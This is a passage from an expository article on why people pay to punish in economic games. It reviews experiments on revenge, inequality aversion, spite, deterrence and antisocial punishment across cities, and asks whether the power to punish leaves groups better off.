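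In a 2011 online discussion of Xiao's paper, the commenter Hugo Mercier raised the case of a Pennsylvania judge corrupted by a company that ran juvenile detention centres and wanted more convictions. Xiao replied that punishment may become less effective when enforcers earn revenue from prisons. She also wondered whether motives other than money would have the same effect. A spiteful or prejudiced enforcer might weaken the message that punishment sends just as much.

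Later work, including *The motive matters*, suggests that punishment sends a stronger signal about norms when people think it benefits others and not just the institution that imposes it. This could help to explain why fines often raise contributions in public goods games but backfired in a 2003 trust game experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a partner and hopes to get some of it back, so an investor who threatens a fine gains if the partner complies. The punishers in Fehr and Gächter's public goods game had nothing to gain. Players therefore had less reason to suspect their motives, and the fines may have worked better than they would have if the punishers had stood to gain.

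## Why do people in experiments pay to punish?

In most experiments the fines go back to the experimenter, so greed can't explain why players pay to impose them. Several other motives can, and the usual games don't distinguish between them. When the contributor in the public goods game pays 4 tokens to fine the free rider 12, the contributor may want revenge for the free rider's bad behavior, or may want to deter the free rider from doing it again. The fine also cuts the free rider's lead from 20 tokens to 12, which would please anyone who dislikes inequality or wants to come out ahead.

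Free riding leaves contributors with less and also puts the free rider ahead of them, so loss and inequality occur together. Because the fine is three times the fee, any punishment of the free rider also narrows the gap. If the fine equalled the fee, the contributor would end with 20 tokens and the free rider with 40, so the free rider would still be 20 tokens ahead.

In other situations the motives lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants revenge will punish a person who wronged them even if that person is poorer than they are. Someone who dislikes being behind will punish only a person who has more, and stop once the two are level. An egalitarian, who also dislikes inequality between other people, will punish when a bystander has fallen behind too. A competitive player keeps punishing after drawing level, and will punish an innocent person as readily as a cheat if this brings a relative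 gain. A psychologically spiteful player wants the other to lose, whatever the other has done and whoever is ahead. Someone who only wants to deter has no reason to pay for a fine that the target will never notice.

### Fines that cannot close the gap

In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) varied how many tokens a fine took from its target for each token the punisher spent. Students in Zurich played once, in groups of three. A player who cooperated lost 8 tokens and gave each of the other two 12. Each player earned 20 if everyone defected and 36 if everyone cooperated. A lone defector earned 44, while the two cooperators each earned 24.

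For 120 of the players, each token spent on punishment removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. For another 93, it removed 1 token from either. Players stated in advance whom they would punish in each possible case.

| Who punished whom | Fine larger than fee | Fine equal to fee |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68% | 60% |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 7% | 0% |
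| Defectors punishing defectors | 40% | 2% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34% | 0% |

When punishing could no longer change the payoff gap between punisher and target, only one of 46 defectors still paid to punish. Cooperators continued to punish, and those who did took about as much from a defector as before (8.0 tokens on average, compared with 8.3), although this cost them about two and a half times as much.

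Falk and his colleagues conclude that defectors punish out of spite, in the sense that they want to widen the gap between themselves and others, and that cooperators punish mainly to retaliate. A dislike of inequality does not easily explain the cooperators' behaviour. A cooperator with 24 tokens who spends 8 to fine a defector 8 remains 20 behind the defector and falls 8 behind the other cooperator, so inequality in the group increases.

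The experiment also tested a theory in which players care only about how their own payoff compares with the group's total or average. Such players would have fined cooperators, because that was the cheaper way to lower the total. But of the 73 cooperators in the treatment with larger fines, 45 fined only defectors and 5 fined both defectors and cooperators.

The case for spite among defectors is weaker, because the treatment with equal fees and fines also made punishment more expensive. Taking a token from a cooperator cost one token instead of 0.3. Defectors had already shown that they cared about their own earnings, so they may have stopped punishing because of the price. Cooperators were much less sensitive to the price, but we can't infer much about defectors from that.

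Punishment also depends on how people state their decisions. When Falk and colleagues had another 102 students respond to what the others had actually done, instead of planning for every case, cooperators fined defectors almost twice as heavily. Only 17 per cent of defectors fined cooperators, half the share in the first version. Asking people to plan ahead may therefore understate anger at cheats and overstate how many people punish cooperators.

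### Theft from richer and poorer players

Another approach is to keep the victim's loss the same and vary whether the cheat ends up with more than the victim. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, recruited 560 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paired them. The first player in each pair could take 20 cents from the second, who could then pay 10 cents to fine the first player 30. The second player always started with 70 cents, but the first started with 10, 30 or 70.

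| Thief's position after the theft | Before theft (victim, thief) | After theft | After theft and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still behind | 70, 10 | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| Level | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| Ahead | 70, 70 | 50, 90 | 40, 60 |

Across the three versions, 24 per cent of players punished a thief and 12 per cent punished somebody who had taken nothing. Theft made punishment more likely only when it left the thief with more money than the victim. Victims who lost 20 cents but still had at least as much as the thief punished about as often as players who had lost nothing. Raihani and McAuliffe conclude that people punish because they dislike having less than others, and they found no evidence that people wanted to return the harm.

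That conclusion is too strong for the design. The 280 people who made punishment decisions were spread over six conditions, about 47 in each, which is too few to detect a modest desire for revenge when so few people punish. The thief's wealth may also affect how wrong the theft seems. Taking 20 cents from a richer player may seem more excusable when the thief has only 10 cents than taking it from an equal. Victims who judged the act by its unfairness would then have behaved just like victims who compared payoffs.

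Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found nearly the opposite in a game where players could change each other's wealth. Players punished mainly when someone had inflicted a loss, and inequality was only a secondary consideration. When one player got ahead without taking anything from anyone, others did not reliably punish. Raihani and McAuliffe later moved in the same direction, calling revenge a strong motive and dislike of inequality a weak one in a 2021 paper with Deutchman and Bračič.

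If people punish to reduce inequality, they should punish less when someone else has already reduced it. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) tested this in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* with 320 people in Nice, who played a public goods game once in groups of four. In some groups everybody started with 240 units, and in others the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. After the contributions, half the groups paid a proportional tax, which the experimenters shared out equally. Players then received 60 more units and could spend them on fines, with each unit spent taking three from the person fined, the usual ratio. They had not known about the punishment stage when they contributed, so the threat of a fine could not have influenced how much they gave.

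The tax did not reduce the total amount that people spent on punishing low contributors. People who showed a stronger dislike of inequality in a separate test did not punish more either. The tax did change whom people punished when players had started with unequal amounts. Without the tax, an extra 100 units held by a low contributor raised their punishment by 3.1 points. With the tax, the increase was only 0.7 points, which could be chance. Andersson and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. It suggests that inequality has more influence on which low contributors people punish than on whether they punish at all.

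### Punishment that the target never hears about

Revenge and deterrence are harder to separate, because a cheat who is hurt by a fine also learns that somebody disapproved. Even in a one-shot game, a punisher may hope that the cheat will behave better outside the laboratory. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) addressed this problem by hiding the punishment from its target.

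In their game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee chose whether one of them got back nothing, a quarter or half of the enlarged sum, and a computer chose among the same options for the other. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to make the trustee lose twice the amount spent.

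In the open condition, the trustee received a message about any punishment. In the hidden condition, he received no message and could not tell from his final payment whether he had been fined, because he did not know how much money he had started with. The punishers passed a quiz showing that they understood this. In a third condition, the computer chose both repayments, so the trustee was not to blame for a bad one. The 111 punishers, all men, played 54 such games, each with different partners.

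Punishers more often fined trustees who had returned nothing than those who had returned a fair share, even when the trustee would never find out. They spent less on hidden punishment than on open punishment, so they also cared about communicating disapproval. They punished trustees more heavily for choosing to return nothing than when a computer had made that choice for them. Someone who punished only out of spite or a dislike of inequality would have treated the two cases alike, because the payoffs were the same.

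The same pattern appeared when the bystander was the victim, though people punished less on someone else's behalf. The evidence for hidden punishment was weaker in this case, and the effect on the amount spent fell just short of statistical significance.

Crockett and colleagues say that hidden punishment cannot be altruistic, because it brings no social benefit. That is true within the game, where the trustee learns nothing, but less clear in the evolutionary models, where a fine usually works by making the punished player less successful, whether or not that player knows why. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that hidden punishment resembles what most of those models assume.

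People may have spent more on open punishment than on hidden punishment because they wanted to deter, or because they wanted the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. When participants rated their motives on a five-point scale, deterrence averaged 3.1 and retribution 1.8. Those who rated deterrence highly spent more on open punishment than on hidden punishment, but how people rated retribution was unrelated to how they punished. Either they did not recognise their desire for revenge or they preferred not to admit it.

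People may also punish in secret out of habit. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that they are following a rule of thumb that protects their reputation in ordinary life, even when nobody is watching. If so, they sincerely want cheats to suffer, but the wish comes from dealings in which punishing had consequences.

### Six games and nine strategies

These experiments show which motives have some effect on average, but not how many people act on each one. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to find out by giving the same people several games and seeing which motive fit all of each person's decisions. They recruited nationally representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States.

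Each participant played six one-shot games in which another player might take 20 pence. The participant could then usually pay 10 pence to fine that player 30 pence.

| Game | Before theft (participant, other) | After theft | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 10 | 50, 30 | Thief is still behind |
| B | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | Theft makes them level |
| C | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | A computer decides whether the theft happens |
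| D | 70, 30 | 50, 50 | Paying 10 takes only 10 |
| E | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | Thief gets ahead |
| F | 100, 70 | 100, 90 | Victim is a third player, who drops from 70 to 50 |

In each game, participants decided what to do if the other player stole and what to do if the other player did nothing, making twelve decisions in all. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani defined nine strategies, each with its own pattern of punishing, and counted the people whose twelve decisions all matched a single strategy.

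| Strategy | Whom it punishes | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | Thieves in E and F | 136 | 6.8% |
| Avoid being behind | Thieves in E | 129 | 6.4% |
| Norm-enforcing | Thieves in every game except C | 24 | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | Thieves in A, B, D and E | 15 | 0.7% |
| Revenge | Thieves in every game except F | 11 | 0.5% |
| Competitive | Everybody in every game except D | 4 | 0.2% |
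| Seek to get ahead | Thieves in B and C | 2 | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only people who did not steal, in every game | 0 | 0% |
| No exact match | | 816 | 40.6% |

The largest group never paid to punish anyone. Among the rest, 265 people used one of the two strategies based on inequality, while 39 punished for deterrence or norm enforcement. Only six people consistently punished to improve their own position. Nobody punished only the innocent in all six games, although some participants punished innocent players in particular games.

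The price probably kept some people from punishing. Of those who never punished, 72 per cent agreed that they did not want to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free. The egalitarian strategy requires two punishments and the competitive one requires ten, so a person who disliked spending money might have favoured the egalitarian pattern because it was cheaper. Claessens and colleagues reply that they paid each participant for only one randomly chosen game, and that some expensive patterns were common, including punishing everybody every time.

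Some of the people who fit no strategy had clear patterns. A common one was to punish only the thief in game F, and another was to punish the thief in all six games. Other people probably made mistakes. If people slipped in 5 per cent of their decisions, only about 54 per cent of those with a definite strategy would follow it in all twelve.

To include everyone, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani also fitted a statistical model that allows for such slips. It assumes that the population contains the nine strategies and people who choose at random. If pₛ is the share of people with strategy s, the predicted share who punish in decision j is

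θⱼ = Σₛ pₛ × Pr(punish | s, j).

The last term is 0.95 if strategy s requires punishment in that decision, 0.05 if it does not, and 0.5 for people who choose at random. The estimated shares are those that best fit the decisions.

In the model, never punishing is still the most common strategy, followed by the egalitarian one. Norm enforcement and seeking to get ahead tie for third, above the competitive and antisocial strategies, although only two of the 2,010 people matched the pattern for seeking to get ahead. The model does not distinguish clearly between the remaining strategies.

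The equation helps explain the difference. It predicts how many people punish in each decision, but doesn't account for which decisions the same person made. If 10 per cent of people punish only the thief in game E and a different 10 per cent punish only the thief in game F, the punishment rates are the same as if one group of egalitarians, 10 per cent of the population, punished in both games. When the researchers added a strategy of punishing only in game F, the estimate for egalitarians fell and the estimate for people who avoid being behind rose. Seeking to get ahead may look popular partly because some people punished thieves in games B and C as part of a broader pattern, such as punishing every thief.

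The raw counts therefore seem the safer way to estimate how common each strategy is, even though they leave out two fifths of the sample. Under both methods, most people either never punish or do not consistently follow a deterrent or competitive strategy.

The games also can't fully establish the motives that the strategies are named after. All six games were one-shot, so nobody could influence how the target treated them later, and people who punish to deter may have seen no point in punishing. The test for deterrence was whether someone punished deliberate thieves but not a player who gained because of the computer. Many people who want revenge would make the same distinction, as the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment did, but the revenge strategy requires people to punish the player who merely benefited from the computer's choice. Some of the 15 people in the deterrent group may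 therefore have wanted revenge. People who punished every thief in all six games, including the player who benefited from the computer's choice, appear in none of the nine groups.

If people punish innocent players to improve their own relative position, they should stop when the fine equals the fee. Defectors did stop in the Zurich experiment by Falk and colleagues, but Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani found no drop in punishment in Game D. Antisocial punishment therefore probably has more than one motive. Some of it may also be carelessness, since 38 per cent of participants in the Claessens study did not believe that their decisions affected anyone's real earnings.

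Participants' traits and attitudes were associated with their punishment strategies, though the effects were small to medium. People who shared more generously in a separate task were more likely either never to punish or to punish as egalitarians. Religious and conservative participants were less likely to refrain from punishing. Among Americans, those with more authoritarian attitudes were more likely to punish to avoid being behind or to get ahead. Participants could often describe their own strategies, particularly the egalitarians and norm enforcers, but reports of deterrence did not clearly match behaviour. Crockett and colleagues had found that reports of deterrence matched behaviour but reports of retribution did not, so self-reports do not look like a reliable way to identify motives in either experiment.

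### Are punishers cooperators?

The models that link cooperating with punishing depend on the same people doing both. In the Zurich experiment, cooperators punished defectors more often than defectors did, and in Fehr and Gächter's experiment cooperators carried out most of the punishment. But when players know that others can fine them, their contributions are a poor guide to how cooperative they are. Some contribute only out of fear, and others would gladly cooperate but hold back because they expect little from the rest of the group.

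Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, used a separate task to measure people's inclination to cooperate, asking how much they would contribute for each amount their group might give. About 49 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others did, and 27 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The rest fit neither description. Everyone then played a public goods game once with strangers.

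Without punishment, the conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 tokens on average and the free riders 1.9. When punishment was possible, free riders contributed nearly as much as conditional cooperators and punished as much. Among players who met someone contributing less than they did, 57 per cent of free riders and 44 per cent of conditional cooperators paid to impose a fine. With only 46 people in this comparison, the difference means little, but there is no sign that free riders leave punishment to others.

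Conditional cooperators and free riders reported similar anger at low contributors. When the rest of the group gave a lot, however, conditional cooperators were more likely to fine a low contributor, and free riders were less likely to. In a second study with 272 people, a random draw after the contributions decided whether each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens or only 1 from the target. The draw changed whether punishment could narrow the earnings gap between punisher and target, without changing anything earlier in the game. Weber, Weisel and Gächter conclude that the two types have comparable motives for punishing.

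This is the one-shot experiment mentioned earlier as consistent with selfish punishment, but its free riders differ from Eldakar and Wilson's selfish punishers. They would have preferred to give nothing, but they contributed once punishment was possible. They then fined people who gave less, so to an onlooker they would have looked like strong reciprocators.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, made a minority of participants immune to punishment. These players learned to contribute less, even though the people around them were cooperating, but many kept punishing others for not contributing. If cooperation and punishment came from a single taste for fairness, the immune players should have kept doing both.

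A larger experiment found more of a connection. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 people by both cooperation and punishment and found that the two matched for most of them. They also found a sizeable share of free riders who punished defectors, and conditional cooperators who did not punish. Cooperation and punishment therefore seem to be loosely linked in human populations, somewhere between the perfectly linked and completely separate traits in Lehmann and colleagues' model. Those experiments measure how people behave, however, and can't show whether people inherit or learn the two traits together.

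Some of the disagreement may come from treating all punishment as one thing. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, had 453 adults from the Tokyo suburbs play two punishment games. In the ultimatum game, they could reject an unfair offer made to them. In a third-party game, they watched one player share money with another and could pay to fine an unfair sharer four times what they paid. The participants also played seven other games, including dictator and trust games, which the researchers used to score how generous and cooperative each person was, with zero as the average of the whole sample.

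| Behaviour | People | Average cooperation score |
|---|---|---|
| Punished only as an onlooker | 61 | 0.53 |
| Punished as an onlooker and rejected unfair offers | 144 | 0.35 |
| Only rejected unfair offers | 119 | −0.33 |
| Did neither | 129 | −0.29 |

Players who rejected at least one unfair offer had almost the same average cooperation score as players who accepted them all. People who punished as onlookers tended to be more cooperative, but people who only rejected offers made to themselves scored well below average. Yamagishi and colleagues call these 119 people spiteful punishers. They had a stronger preference than the altruistic punishers for exploiting a partner who cooperated with them.

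"Spiteful" is a doubtful label for these punishers. Their average score is almost the same as that of people who did not punish (−0.29, calculated from the group figures), so they were no more than ordinarily selfish. They punished people who had treated them badly and ignored offences against others, which fits revenge or a refusal to accept lower status at least as well as spite. The experiment did not test whether they would harm someone who had done nothing to them.

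Yamagishi and his co-workers also scanned the participants' brains. The left caudate nucleus, a region involved in processing rewards, was larger in the people who only rejected offers than in those who punished in both games. The researchers suggest that spiteful punishers take pleasure in seeing the target suffer, while altruistic punishers act more deliberately. The difference in volume was only just significant with each of three measurement methods (p between 0.035 and 0.044). A larger region doesn't prove that a person feels more pleasure, and the researchers accept that the link between its size and its activity still needs to be established.

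### How common is spite?

Claims that many people are spiteful often rest on experiments in which participants can only harm a stranger or do nothing. In some of them, 10 to 40 per cent choose harm, but participants who would rather help cannot. The online game in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* also let people help. Its 346 participants earned points in the first part, then could do nothing or spend up to 10 points to raise or lower another player's score by three times the amount spent.

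Two thirds of the participants raised the other player's score, a quarter did nothing, and 8.4 per cent (29 people) lowered it. Of the 16 people in this last group who answered a question about what they had done, only 9 correctly said that they had reduced the other player's score. The other 7 may not have wanted to admit it, or they may have misunderstood, in which case the true share of deliberate spite could be lower than 8 per cent.

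The experimenters also told some participants what earlier players had supposedly done. People who heard about spiteful behaviour were about 1.25 points less generous, on a scale from −10 to 10, than those who heard about generous behaviour, but most still raised the other player's score. The design may have encouraged generosity, because the first part resembled a game of trust and the instructions called the other player a "partner".

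Nobody had provoked these participants, so we can learn little from the result about spite towards people who have behaved badly. A spiteful disposition and a sense of justice may both lead someone to punish bad behaviour. In *Individual differences in spite predict costly third‐party punishment*, Martínez and Maner found across four studies that more spiteful people paid more to punish those who had been selfish towards somebody else, even after controlling for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. A desire for retribution statistically accounted for the link.

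This finding conflicts with Yamagishi and colleagues' assumption that spite doesn't motivate onlookers to punish. People may need some willingness to hurt others to act on a sense of justice, and spiteful people may welcome an offence as an excuse to hurt someone. In one of the four studies, spiteful people also paid to punish generous behaviour. There, spite was linked to punishment through a wish to threaten the other person rather than a desire for retribution. If spiteful people mostly punish the selfish, their fines could support cooperation as well as anyone else's, but the benefit shrinks if they often punish the generous too.

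### Punishment as competition

Raihani and Bshary propose that much human punishment has a competitive function. Hurting a target can leave the punisher level with or ahead of them, even if the target's behaviour never changes. As earlier sections showed, this can be an advantage when a few rivals compete mainly with one another. On this account, people could punish someone who has done nothing wrong and harmed no one. Any effect on the target's later behaviour would be a useful side effect that came later, as in Forber and Smead's idea that punishment began as spite.

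Raihani and Bshary point out that people in standard experiments could easily be punishing for competitive reasons. The fine is usually larger than the fee the punisher pays, so punishing usually improves the punisher's position relative to the target. In some experiments the fine has been a percentage of the target's earnings, so the same fee takes more from a defector, who has earned the most, than from a cooperator. Punishers might therefore seem to be targeting bad behaviour when they are targeting high earnings.

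Punishing high earners could still help cooperation, because defectors tend to be the high earners in a mixed group. Raihani and Bshary cite models in which punishment based on payoffs supports cooperation at least as well as punishment based on behaviour. Payoffs may also be easier to observe. For example, a hunter can see who has the most meat without knowing who shirked.

One objection to Raihani and Bshary's competitive function is that it groups people who want to draw level with people who want to get ahead. This makes competition look like a much more common motive than it is, because Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani found 265 people whose decisions matched a dislike of inequality and only six who consistently sought an advantage. The two groups also behave differently. In game B, where a thief has only drawn level, someone who dislikes inequality leaves the thief alone, while a competitive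 player pays 10 pence to get 20 pence ahead.

Raihani and Bshary could answer that a motive can differ from its evolutionary function. People may want only to avoid falling behind, and natural selection may have given them this wish because it stopped rivals from pulling away. But competition alone doesn't explain why people don't also punish rivals who are level or behind. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, harming one's only rival brings the same relative gain in every case. Something else, such as the danger of retaliation or the loss of a useful partner, would have to make it unwise to attack a rival who isn't ahead.

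Game F shows how hard it is to separate motives, even with carefully chosen payoffs. If the onlooker fines the thief, the onlooker, thief and victim go from 100, 90 and 50 pence to 90, 60 and 50. This makes the group more equal, because the sum of the gaps between the players falls from 100 to 80 pence, but it also widens the onlooker's lead over the thief from 10 to 30. Only the decisions in the other games show that most people who punished in Game F were not trying to get ahead of everyone.

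Competition also doesn't explain why 60 per cent of cooperators in Zurich paid to punish defectors when the fine equalled the fee. Punishing didn't improve their payoff relative to the defector's, and it lowered their payoff relative to the other cooperator's. Nor does competition explain why the men punished deliberate unfairness more than the computer's choices, because a competitor should care only about the payoffs. Competitive motives can explain some punishment, especially by defectors, but revenge seems to be a separate motive.

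Whatever punishment is for, people may also carry habits from repeated dealings into one-shot games. Even hidden revenge could then come from a disposition that benefits the punisher in ordinary life. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared the explanation that punishment evolved to maintain cooperative norms in a group with the explanation that it evolved to increase a person's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the two predicted different behaviour, the participants behaved as the second predicted.

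The competitive account also assumes that people carry a motive into experiments from the setting where it evolved, so it faces Fehr and Henrich's objection that people can tell one-shot games from repeated ones. A participant who reduces a stranger's bonus by 30 pence in an online game has not gained on a real rival, because the two will probably never compete again. If the wish to come out ahead evolved among a few local rivals, acting on it in these games is as much a misplaced habit as revenge would be.

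## When does the power to punish leave a group better off?

Whatever the punishers' motives, punishment affects both how much people contribute and how much they have left after fees and fines. Experimenters often call punishment effective when contributions rise, but a group can contribute more and still end up poorer.

In the public goods game described at the start, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings. Each token spent on punishing removes 4, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. The group therefore gains only if

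0.6 × (extra tokens contributed) > 4 × (tokens spent on punishing).

To leave the group better off, each token spent on punishing has to bring in nearly seven extra tokens of contributions. In the opening example, two contributors spent 8 tokens to fine a free rider, and the group lost a total of 32 tokens. If the free rider then contributes everything, the group earns 12 tokens more in each later round and recovers its loss by the third of those rounds. If the group splits up sooner, its members would have earned more without the punishment.

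### Sixteen cities

The best-known comparison across societies is *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008). In it, 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities played this game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Nobody learned who had fined them. The students were of similar age and social background in every city, so differences between cities were unlikely to come from the mix of players.

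Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, and they fell over time almost everywhere. With punishment, they held steady or rose, but their levels differed widely between cities, some of which are shown below.

| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Change in earnings per round, before fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
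| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +3.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

The last column shows the value of the change in contributions, at 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. Students in Boston would lose their whole gain if they spent an average of 1.3 tokens a round on fining one another. Students in Muscat contributed as much without punishment as with it, so the fees and fines only reduced their earnings.

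These losses were large in some places. With punishment, average earnings in the best-paid city were at least two and a half times those in the worst-paid. Even in Boston, where contributions were highest, students earned only 30.8 tokens a round before fees and fines, so students in the worst-paid city can't have kept much more than 12 on average. They would have had 20 each if nobody had contributed or punished.

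Students in every city fined people who contributed less than they did, to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. According to *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014), it made up 6 per cent of punishment in Melbourne and 48 per cent in Muscat. The more a city's students spent on it, the less they contributed on average (a rank correlation of −0.90) and the less the option to punish raised their contributions (−0.76). Fines also raised low contributors' contributions less in cities with more antisocial punishment, perhaps because a player who expects a fine either way has little reason to contribute more.

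Herrmann and colleagues then compared the results with each country's survey answers on whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging can be justified, and with an index of its rule of law, covering the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was heavier where people were more tolerant of cheating the public and where the rule of law was weaker. Students fined low contributors more where people disapproved of such cheating more strongly.

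This could mean that people learn to spare cooperators by growing up in a society with fair institutions. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 groups of students. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that a readiness to punish cooperators could itself weaken the rule of law, or that something else could cause both. Yong (2008) describes in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* a commentary by Herbert Gintis that linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. Yong objects that students in Chengdu, China, also seldom punished cooperators.

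Antisocial punishment may reduce cooperation, but the level of cooperation may also affect antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how common cooperation was in a two-player game. Antisocial punishment rose when cooperation was common, whereas across cities it is higher where cooperation is lower. Low cooperation therefore doesn't seem to make people punish cooperators, at least in pairs. In the cities, fines on cooperators may instead drive contributions down.

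Other studies also find that punishment varies across societies. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich and colleagues (2006) had 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents play bargaining games. In some populations, people punished excessive generosity. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* compared Americans and Indians in a two-player stealing game. Indians were about ten times as likely as Americans to punish a partner who had stolen nothing.

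Balliet and Van Lange's 2013 meta-analysis of 83 studies, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, found that punishment raised contributions more in societies where people trust one another more. This fits the pattern across cities, but whether a group gains also depends on what punishment costs. Groups in a high-trust society could still lose by punishing if they would have cooperated fairly well anyway.

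### Why would anyone fine a cooperator?

Revenge is the most obvious explanation, and Herrmann and colleagues find some support for it. Across all 16 cities combined, students who had been fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, but only seven cities showed this clearly on their own. As noted earlier, revenge also cannot explain the fines on cooperators in the first round.

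*Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) proposes that antisocial punishment is aggression that people use to compete for status. As in the earlier argument about local competition, harming a rival can benefit the punisher even though the group loses. Bryson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a family that shares a pie. If there can only be one pie, each person does better only by taking a larger slice, but if the family can bake more, it makes sense to help the baker. People who have lived with scarcity might therefore see a generous stranger as a rival. People might also treat strangers as outsiders in societies where most cooperation takes place within close networks, and Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in such societies.

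An experiment in Namibia supports the claim about scarcity. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann reported in 2014 that herders from areas with poorer grazing were more willing to pay to destroy another person's money than herders of the same ethnic group with better grazing. However, the herders only chose whether to harm someone, and had no earlier contributions to respond to.

Competition for partners may be another reason people punish high contributors. If people prefer generous partners, a less generous person can try to look better or try to make the generous ones give less. Pleasant and Barclay tested this in 2018 with a public goods game. Players punished high contributors more when they were competing to be chosen for a later trust game than when there was no later game.

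This could help to explain an odd result in Kuběna and colleagues' experiment, which used groups of 12 so that the most generous player would stand out. The 118 players changed groups after every round. Fines fell as contributions rose, but rose again for about the top quarter of contributors. The most generous players received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, compared with 0.16 for the others above the median. About a fifth of the players punished the most generous, and they contributed less than the rest. A wish for equality can't explain their behaviour, because the biggest contributors earned the least before punishment. Players didn't choose partners in this game either, though they may have brought the habit of resenting do-gooders into it.

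The status explanation has a similar difficulty, because punishers in the 16 cities were anonymous and could not have gained a reputation for toughness there. Sylwester and colleagues' explanation therefore depends on the students having brought the habit from places where punishers are visible. Bryson and colleagues suggest that status is the gain left unexplained in Powers and colleagues' model, but the model shows only that antisocial punishers must gain something, which need not be status.

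Some of this punishment may not harm cooperation. Sylwester and colleagues point out that in 12 of the 16 cities, students who received antisocial punishment did not contribute less afterwards. Bryson and colleagues describe cases in which the lowest contributor fined the second lowest, apparently to make that player contribute more. A free rider who does this resembles the selfish punishers discussed earlier, although the act counts as antisocial under the experimenters' definition. The fees and fines still reduce the group's earnings.

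### A longer game

Most early experiments were short. *Winners don't punish*, a 2008 paper by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, reviewed them and found that punishment usually left average earnings unchanged or lower, with a single exception. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that the experiments had ended too soon, and in the same year they published a comparison of games lasting 10 and 50 rounds.

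With 50 rounds, players who could punish earned considerably more than players who could not. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter attributes this to free riders learning that there are punishers around, after which the threat is enough. Contributions stay high while fines become rare. According to Discover, players who knew the game would be long were already earning more in the early rounds, but average earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth, when there were no later rounds for the threat to affect.

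Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, repeated the comparison over 30 rounds in Melbourne, with the same 20 tokens and 1-for-3 fines as the opening example. During the first 15 rounds, players who could punish contributed twice as much as those who couldn't, but earned almost the same. In the last 15 rounds, players who could punish earned 27.7 tokens a round, compared with 22.7 for those who couldn't. Their losses from fees and fines, calculated from the contributions, fell from about 3.8 tokens per player per round to 1.2.

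*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) found the same early loss. Groups that could fine one another earned less at first than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings rose steadily over 40 rounds, while no other group's did.

These results support punishment only where the same people stay together. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (2020), players could preserve a benefit for later groups, who could not repay them. Punishment within each group helped more generations benefit. However, average earnings among the 420 participants did not differ significantly with and without punishment, because fees and fines offset the gain.

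Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) raise a further doubt about long games. In the laboratory, every player starts each round with a fresh 20 tokens. Outside it, a hunter beaten for shirking may be too weak to hunt well the next day, and so may those who did the beating. The smaller catch then weakens everyone further. Players usually punish most in the early rounds, when such losses would have the longest time to grow, so a longer game could leave the group worse off. But cooperation could still collapse without punishment, so whether punishment helps the group depends on how much it harms the next day's work.

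### The price of a fine

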